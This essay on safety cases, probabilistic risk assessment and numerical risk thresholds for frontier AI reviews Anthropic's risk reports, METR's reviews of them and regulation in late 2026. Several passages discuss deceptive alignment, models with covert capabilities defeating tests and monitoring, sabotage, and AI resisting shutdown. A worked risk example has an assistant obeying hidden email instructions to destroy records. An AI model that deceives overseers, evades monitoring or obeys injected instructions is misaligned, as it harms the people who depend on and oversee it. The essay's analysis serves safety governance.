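British nuclear engineers formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Feakins and colleagues write that, in established practice, engineers start the case when development starts and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. They say developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) instead make the case for a finished model, arguing that it is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong.

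Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aviation, where engineers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but an aircraft is safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design. People who write AI safety cases justify the method by its record in industries like this one. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if AI developers use the name "safety case" without the methods behind it.

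Their case study shows what they would prefer. It uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links goals to the arguments and evidence supporting them. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events:

- **Deceptive alignment:** the model only appears to share its developers' aims.
- **Dangerous knowledge:** the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

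The next part of the case is an argument that the developer controls each event during development, at release and after release. For weapons, the developer accepts that it cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data. It trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, then adds more safety training because that method is imperfect. Finally, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This leaves a clear record of who decided what, but the top goal contains no failure rate, and nobody in the example calculates how much risk remains.

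People who build AI safety cases had already partly answered this criticism. Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 framework Feakins and colleagues criticise, said they had deliberately focused on deployment decisions and that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about further training. Later work from the UK AI Security Institute discusses steps during development, though Feakins and colleagues find the discussion too brief. Lee and colleagues give a stronger reason for making the safety case late, which is that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it.

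Records from development can reveal poor decisions that no test of the finished model would catch, so starting the safety case earlier would make it more complete. But without a service record like aviation's, it still wouldn't provide a failure rate.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in 2025. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Greenblatt's essay recommends publishing risk reports instead. Someone writing a safety case has to conclude that the system is safe, and so has a motive to look for supporting evidence, whereas a risk report can conclude that the risk is high. Feakins and colleagues see this as an argument against badly made safety cases, since making a good one involves gathering evidence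 about risk throughout development. Their remedy does not fully answer Greenblatt, because the developer would still be arguing for its own product.

### Why developers' safety levels are not SILs

Feakins and colleagues also suggest that equivalents of SILs for frontier AI could be a useful subject for research, despite engineers' long-standing reservations about SILs. They see a possible starting point in the levels that developers already use, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. The names sound alike, but these levels do a different job:

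| | Safety integrity level | Developer's capability level |
|---|---|---|
| What determines it | How often a hazard arises, and how often people will tolerate the accident | What the model can do |
| What it applies to | One safety function | A whole model |
| What it requires | A limit on dangerous failures, and suitable development methods | Safeguards, for example against misuse or theft of the model |
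| Permitted failure rate | Stated for each level | None |
| What a higher level means | The function must fail less often | The model could do more harm and needs stronger safeguards |
| Who can change the rules | A standards committee | The developer |

A developer could therefore meet its own safety level with a filter for dangerous biology questions without specifying how many such questions the filter may miss. An equivalent of a SIL would have to set a limit, for instance that the model gives useful answers to at most one in 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon.

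Justifying that figure would require knowing how often people make such requests, how often useful help leads to an attack, and how many attacks society will tolerate. The last is especially difficult because, as Feakins and colleagues point out, if a harm is bad enough to count as infinite, even a negligible probability produces an infinite risk. British safety regulation avoids this problem by requiring that risk be reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. That rule can guide a decision, but it doesn't supply the tolerable frequency that a SIL calculation starts from.

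Developers can also revise their own levels and commitments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

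### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

Anthropic has published risk reports of the kind Greenblatt recommends. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models it had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Its section on misalignment, which is about models acting against their developers' intentions, rests on eight claims:

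| Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Unknown misalignment that is severe and affects most behaviour | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
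| Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment that affects most behaviour | Somewhat likely |
| The analysis of possible threats | Sufficient |
| Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately | Low |

Words like these can cover wide ranges of probability. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10%. If Anthropic meant the same, and "somewhat likely" meant a 60% chance of mitigation, the table would allow up to a 4% chance that severe, widespread misalignment exists and that Anthropic would fail to mitigate any catastrophe it caused. The intended probability could also be much smaller, but readers cannot tell from the wording.

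The claims also depend on one another. A model with strong covert capabilities could deliberately defeat the tests and monitoring that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic's failure to find severe misalignment would then be weak evidence that none exists, and several claims would fail from this common cause. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities and more frequent test awareness among the report's limitations.

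Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these claims for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

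The reviewers relied mostly on the argument from lack of ability. Their conclusion does not cover Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released by November.

Reviews of other sections and earlier reports follow a similar pattern:

| Review | What METR accepted | What it questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The risk was very low but not negligible | Several of the supporting claims were weak |
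| Automated research, February 2026 report | – | The report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low |
| Automated research, August 2026 report | Catastrophic risk from the July models was low | The models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

METR's review of Opus 4.6 (2026) relied partly on several weeks of use without a major incident. A record that short is little evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in many years. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the argument that models would not dangerously speed up research and development. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November.

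### Risk assessment without failure data

Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened. They break an accident into smaller events, such as a pump failing or an operator missing an alarm, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. A 1975 study of American reactors was the first to use this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, on a large scale.

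*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method does not transfer directly. Engineers can look up how often a pump fails, but a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in a way that nobody put in the diagram. The paper compares the task to assessing a control system whose logic might rewrite itself during operation.

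In one form of risk assessment, assessors start with a system's capabilities, knowledge and tools, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then work backwards from possible harms to what would make them possible. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, for instance one order of magnitude wide, and record the assumptions behind each choice. A band of that width is as wide as a safety integrity level (SIL) band, so assessors could label the results with SILs. The labels would be misleading, though, because assessors may have placed the bands mostly by judgement.

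Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describe a more numerical method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025. It works roughly like this:

1. Choose a scenario, such as a certain kind of attacker using AI against a certain kind of target.
2. Divide it into the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the size of the harm.
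3. Use historical data to estimate these figures without AI.
4. Show experts how the AI model performs on relevant tests, and ask how much it would change each figure.
5. Fit a beta distribution to the experts' estimates of each probability.
6. Draw a random value for every quantity, combine them and repeat many times. The spread of the results is the range of the estimate.

Assessors could estimate the risk from an office assistant in much the same way. Suppose an attacker sends a company an email with hidden instructions to destroy its records. The experts' estimates below are invented, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value:

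| Quantity | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 10 | 3 to 30 |
| Chance that the assistant follows the instructions | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| Chance that the safeguards miss it | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| Chance that the backups fail too | 1% | 0.3% to 3% |

The middle estimates multiply to 10⁻³, or one permanent loss of records in 1,000 years. The overall range depends on how the experts' errors are related. (For simplicity, the calculation uses a bell curve on a logarithmic scale for each quantity instead of a beta distribution.)

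| Errors in the four estimates | 90% range for a permanent loss | As an hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, so they partly cancel out | Once in 10,000 years to once in 100 years | SIL 3 to just outside SIL 2 |
| All in the same direction | Once in 100,000 years to once in 10 years | SIL 4 to just outside SIL 1 |

If the errors are correlated, the range covers the whole SIL scale. Most current risk models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an assistant that often follows hidden instructions will probably attract more attackers. Modelling these links is laborious because a model with five quantities has ten pairs to consider, and a model with ten quantities has 45.

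Even the wider range covers only one way of losing the records. The assistant might also delete them by mistake, or an attacker might reach them through another program. A SIL requires an upper limit on the total risk, but participants at the workshop warned that many current methods may in effect give only a lower limit, because they model only some of the possible scenarios.

There is also no good way to check the result. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes in these models have not happened. Assessors can vary each input to see how much the result changes. This shows where better evidence would help most, but not whether the result is right. Some researchers use language models in place of scarce human experts. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn of circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system being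 assessed.

They regard risk models as evidence for safety cases, not a replacement for them. The models can also help a company choose between safeguards when the absolute risk is uncertain, because two models with very different totals may still rank the options in the same order. Suppose the experts guessed that the existing safeguards miss one harmful deletion in ten, and the company then installs a database gate and shows that it misses at most one in 1,000. The middle estimate falls from one loss in 1,000 years to at most one in 100,000 years. The tested limit also replaces one of the four guesses, so if the remaining errors all go in the same direction, the range shrinks from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 1,000.

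## What have regulators and reformers asked developers to demonstrate?

Even with an estimate that the database company will lose its records to an attacker at most once in 100,000 years, someone must still decide whether that is rare enough. For the valve on the pressure vessel, the plant's owner and the regulator settled the tolerable frequency before anyone chose a device. Hardly anyone has set a tolerable frequency for AI. A few reformers have proposed numbers or grades of proof, while most lawmakers have asked developers to write and publish their own plans.

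### Numbers and grades of proof

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, sets out a detailed scheme in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). It counts how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. For each additional property, developers would have to provide a stronger kind of evidence before release.

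| Tier | Systems | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three properties | None |
| 1 | One property | Qualitative: safety audits by national authorities, including attempts to make the system misbehave |
| 2 | Two properties | Quantitative: an assessment that puts the risk of major harm below an authorised level |
| 3 | All three | Formal: a proof that the system meets its specifications, including controllability and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
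| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

The tiers depend on what a system can do rather than on what it could damage, which gives some odd results. The institute lists self-driving cars as highly autonomous but not general, and it counts intelligence as high when a system matches human experts at what it does best. A car that drives worse than an expert therefore has only one of the properties, high autonomy, and needs only an audit. If its driving improves to expert level, it moves up to tier 2 and its maker has to quantify the risk. An engineer following ISO 26262 would set the same requirements for both cars, because they would start from the injuries a failure could cause.

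Tier 2 resembles a SIL most closely, but the institute leaves national authorities to set the "authorised level". Levy and Perl's proposed two-stage certificate divides the work in the same way. The database agent probably belongs in tier 3, because the language model behind it is general, often performs at expert level and works with little supervision. Its developer would have to prove, among other things, that it will never resist being turned off. Nobody can yet prove such a statement about a large language model. The institute hopes that AI will soon write conventional, provable programs to replace such models.

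In testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said the risk of extinction that humanity would accept is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He said the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. Russell gave the testimony on 2 December 2025 in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

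That is about 10⁻¹² per hour, almost 900 times lower than the lowest rate in the SIL 4 band. By the rule of three, demonstrating it from experience would take 300 million years without an extinction. Russell does not suggest that anyone can measure such a low rate yet. When asked in the same testimony for a reliable way to put a percentage on the risk, he said this was very difficult, partly because people do not understand how the systems work.

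In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), a newspaper interview, Russell also compares this limit with company leaders' views and concludes that current systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The article gives the leaders' guesses for catastrophic harm from AI as 10% to 25%. These are total probabilities with no stated period, whereas Russell's limit is annual. A 10% risk spread over a century is about 0.1% a year, or 100,000 times the limit. Over a decade, it is about a million times the limit. The ratio is therefore reasonable if the guesses refer to periods of that length, but it compares a proposed limit with opinions rather than measurements.

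Less serious harms would have looser limits. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a webinar summary, reports Russell's suggestion that impersonating a human might be acceptable once a month. A regulator would have to say whether that limit applies to all of an agent's users combined or to each one separately. For an agent that performs a million tasks a day across all its users, once a month means one task in 30 million. For a company that gives the agent 20 tasks a day, it means one in 600.

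### The nuclear comparison

Both proposals cite nuclear power, but their figures differ from each other and from the regulator's. The Future of Life Institute writes that American plants may operate only if experts approve a study putting the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. Russell uses one in ten million in the newspaper interview, but Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports Russell's example as one in a million.

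The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published safety goals in 1986. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, a staff paper to the commissioners, explains how they used numbers:

| Event | Chance per reactor-year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Severe damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | A benchmark below the main goals |
| Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1,000,000 | Proposed in 1986; the NRC stopped work on defining it in 1993 |

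The institute's figure therefore matches the old proposal for a large release, which is 100 times stricter than the benchmark for core damage. If 100 reactors each just met the core-damage benchmark, one of them would suffer core damage about once a century.

Plants also did not have to meet the benchmark to get a licence. In 1990 the commissioners had told their staff not to use the safety goals for specific licensing decisions. In a proposed revision, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2001) calls the goals "not limits" and describes the numbers as aiming points, because the methods and data still left large uncertainties. To judge whether a plant gave adequate protection, the NRC looked at its design, construction, operation and maintenance, and at its compliance with detailed rules. It did consider risk figures when a plant asked to change the terms of its licence.

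*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of four industries, describes the American figures more strictly, as thresholds that operators must show they meet. It reports that France limits reactor failure to one in 100,000, which is ten times stricter than the American figure.

Russell's main point still holds with the corrected nuclear figure. A 1% annual risk of extinction would still be 100 times the core-damage benchmark, and extinction is a far greater loss than a damaged reactor. But the correction weakens the claim that nuclear operators already prove a one-in-a-million or one-in-ten-million figure before they may start.

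### Tiers, margins and red lines

Other proposals focus on how to set limits instead of giving a single value. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a meeting of experts at Oxford, proposes tiers that combine the probability of a harm with its severity. In its illustration, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, whereas chances of 95% and 5% might both be unacceptable. Developers would assign a system to a tier before training it and reassess it up to and after release.

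They think this can work for cyberattacks, since attacks leave records and minor ones will probably come before major ones. Where the error bars are too large, they would instead define tiers by scenario, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial versions below it. They also want a safety buffer below each boundary, wider where measurements are worse and where the harm is greater.

Their report notes that a limit on a single company's risk does not cap the public's total risk, which comes from all developers together. If ten companies each keep the annual chance of a disaster to one in 10,000, the public faces an annual chance of about one in 1,000. To keep the overall chance to one in 10,000, a regulator would have to allow each company only one in 100,000.

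In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds for intolerable risk, with a margin of safety. For some of these thresholds, they would not count a model's guardrails as reducing risk, because users can often get round them.

They also point out that a developer can compare a threshold with the average estimate or with the upper end of its confidence interval. Suppose a rule allows a model to give useful help with at most 1% of dangerous requests, and testers see one such answer in 200 attempts. The estimate of 0.5% passes, but the upper 95% limit of 2.4% fails. To pass on the upper limit with one such answer, the developer would need about 470 attempts. The same model could therefore pass or fail a rule that gives a percentage without stating the confidence required.

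Raman and colleagues support "affirmative safety", an idea that Wasil, Clymer and colleagues set out in a 2024 paper of that name. A developer would have to present a case that its activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator, so failing to find a problem would not be enough. The evidence would cover the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

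Red lines ban specified behaviour rather than limit its rate. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell asked the US Senate to require proof that systems will not copy themselves, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. He described these as minimum conditions, since "safe" was too vague a requirement. A red line still needs an oracle to judge whether behaviour crosses it, and a standard of evidence. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) records that participants in its discussions examined definitions, measurement and political feasibility as conditions for enforcement.

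### Who decides what is tolerable?

In the industries Behrens and Özcan studied, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, and companies have to show that they meet it. AI companies still mostly choose their own limits. Caputo and colleagues think these limits should be set through public deliberation and by governments, because companies would otherwise decide how much risk everyone else must bear. NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world* reports that Russell similarly called on governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

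Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought a technologist in a democracy should quantify the risks and leave the decision to others. Such a decision can take years. The NRC held workshops on the American safety goals in 1981, took public comments in 1982, evaluated a draft for two years and adopted the goals in 1986.

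A government also needs a principle for deriving the number. The NRC's goals combine two principles. Nuclear power should pose no greater risk to society than competing ways of generating electricity, and it should not add significantly to other risks. For the second, the NRC set the limit at 0.1% of the existing risk of accidental death near a plant, with a matching limit for cancer. Kadak (2008), in lecture notes, converts these limits to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for early death and 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year for death from cancer.

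The choice of principle makes a large difference to the testing. Suppose, as before, that human administrators delete records without approval once in 100,000 tasks, and that the company treats this as the existing risk:

| Principle | Limit per task | Clean tasks at 95% confidence | Cost at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the present system | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | $75,000 |
| At most 0.1% of the existing risk | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | $75 million |
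| As low as reasonably practicable | No fixed limit | Depends on the case | Depends on the case |

British nuclear inspectors rely mainly on the last of these. Suppose losing the records would cost $10 million and happens once in 1,000 years, an average of $10,000 a year. A second gate that removed nine-tenths of that risk would save $9,000 a year but cost $20,000 a year to run. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the British principle would probably require it, because a cost of about twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

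"No worse than the present system" is the easiest rule to explain, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers follows it. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as the standard for safety-critical AI because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. For example, an agent might delete records less often than people do but delete every customer's records on the same day. The company could address that objection by setting a separate limit for large losses.

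The rule also weakens if the "present system" keeps changing. Raman and colleagues warn against judging each new model only by the models already on the market. If each release is allowed to add 10% to the risk of the one before, the risk can reach 2.6 times the original after ten releases.

Starr proposed absolute figures for nuclear power: an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, roughly the risk of everyday life, and a design target of 10⁻⁸. Russell's limit, an extinction risk of one in 100 million a year, would add 10⁻⁸ to each person's annual chance of dying, so it is no stricter for an individual than Starr's target for a power station. It looks extreme because extinction would kill everyone at once, which is also a reason to set a lower limit. In the newspaper interview, Russell put the acceptable range at one in 100 million to one in a billion.

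### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to provide numbers but lets them choose the values. Article 9 requires them to judge the remaining risk acceptable and to test against "probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The database agent would probably fall outside both groups unless it served something like critical infrastructure.

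The company that supplies the underlying language model has separate duties if the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". It can meet them by following a voluntary code of practice. Developers who sign the code define their own risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and estimate the probability and severity of harm in numbers or words. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their makers.

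The warehouse truck comes under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. If a safety component uses machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour", its maker must go to an outside inspection body to certify it. It is less clear whether this covers a network whose parameters stay fixed after training. The regulation does not specify failure rates, but engineers can use machinery standards that do, including one based on SILs.

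American state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of a catastrophe but does not specify what probability is material. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

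Congress has passed nothing comparable. In December 2026, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards, the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies.

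Rules for automated driving come closest to setting a numerical target. UN Regulation 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark for avoidable collisions. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, though a manufacturer may justify another measure. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At 20 miles per hour, that is 600 million miles, more than twice Waymo's total in September 2026.

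| Rule | Does it set a failure rate? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, the developer chooses thresholds | The developer for most listed uses; outside bodies for some products |
| EU code of practice | No, the developer defines tiers | The European Commission |
| EU Machinery Regulation | No, but standards can supply one | An outside inspection body |
| California and New York laws | No | The state, mainly from what developers disclose |
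| Illinois law | No | Independent auditors from 2028 |
| Bills before Congress | Not settled | A new federal regulator |
| UN Regulation 157 | No, it uses a careful human driver | National approval authorities |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | A suggested 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | National approval authorities |

### False precision, or a ban?

Critics of numerical limits can point out that nobody could check many of the risk estimates. Raman and colleagues, who favour thresholds, accept that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe involve debatable assumptions and may give a broad range instead of a clear line. The risk model for an attack on the company's records gave a range that covered the whole SIL scale. If a law required 10⁻⁸, a developer could adjust its assumptions until the model produced that figure, and a regulator with no failure data could hardly refute it.

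A bad number can also displace better evidence. At a 1999 workshop that NRC staff held on their safety goals, a representative of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the risk studies were valid and feared that revised goals would be used to relax the rules.

If no developer can prove that a general-purpose agent is controllable, then requiring formal proof amounts to banning such agents, including ones that would do no harm. Caputo and colleagues argue that decisions about risk should count the benefits lost by holding a system back, although they find those benefits even harder to measure than the risks. Legislators may decide that a ban is justified despite the lost benefits, but they should debate it as a ban and not as a technical standard.

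Russell replies that developers bear the burden of proof. According to Stellar Moments, he paraphrases the companies as saying that nobody may impose a requirement on risk because they don't know how to comply with one. He answers that this argument would fail for nuclear power stations, medicines, buildings or aircraft. He adds that if airlines bred giant birds to carry passengers, they could not escape safety rules by explaining that nobody knows how the birds work. The Future of Life Institute argues that firm standards would also push companies to find ways to meet them.

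Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that OpenAI's former safety lead also wants releases of frontier models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

The reply is convincing about who should produce the evidence, but it does not establish what evidence is enough. Nuclear regulation is also a weaker precedent for a strict number than Russell and the institute suggest. Nuclear operators must satisfy a regulator before they start, but American regulators treated their risk figures as goals, and British regulators judge each plant's safety case, relying less on fixed thresholds. A government could likewise require AI developers to produce the evidence without pretending that anyone can verify a figure of 10⁻⁸.

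If a simple gate can block a hazard, such as unapproved deletion, a company could meet a numerical rule without proving anything about the language model, so the rule would not amount to a ban. Nobody has identified a comparable gate for losing control of a highly capable system. For that hazard, a regulator would have to judge a written case without a dependable number, or withhold permission until developers understand their models better. Russell accepts that permission may never come, and says that training a giant black box may not be a feasible way to build AI that meets the guarantees people need.
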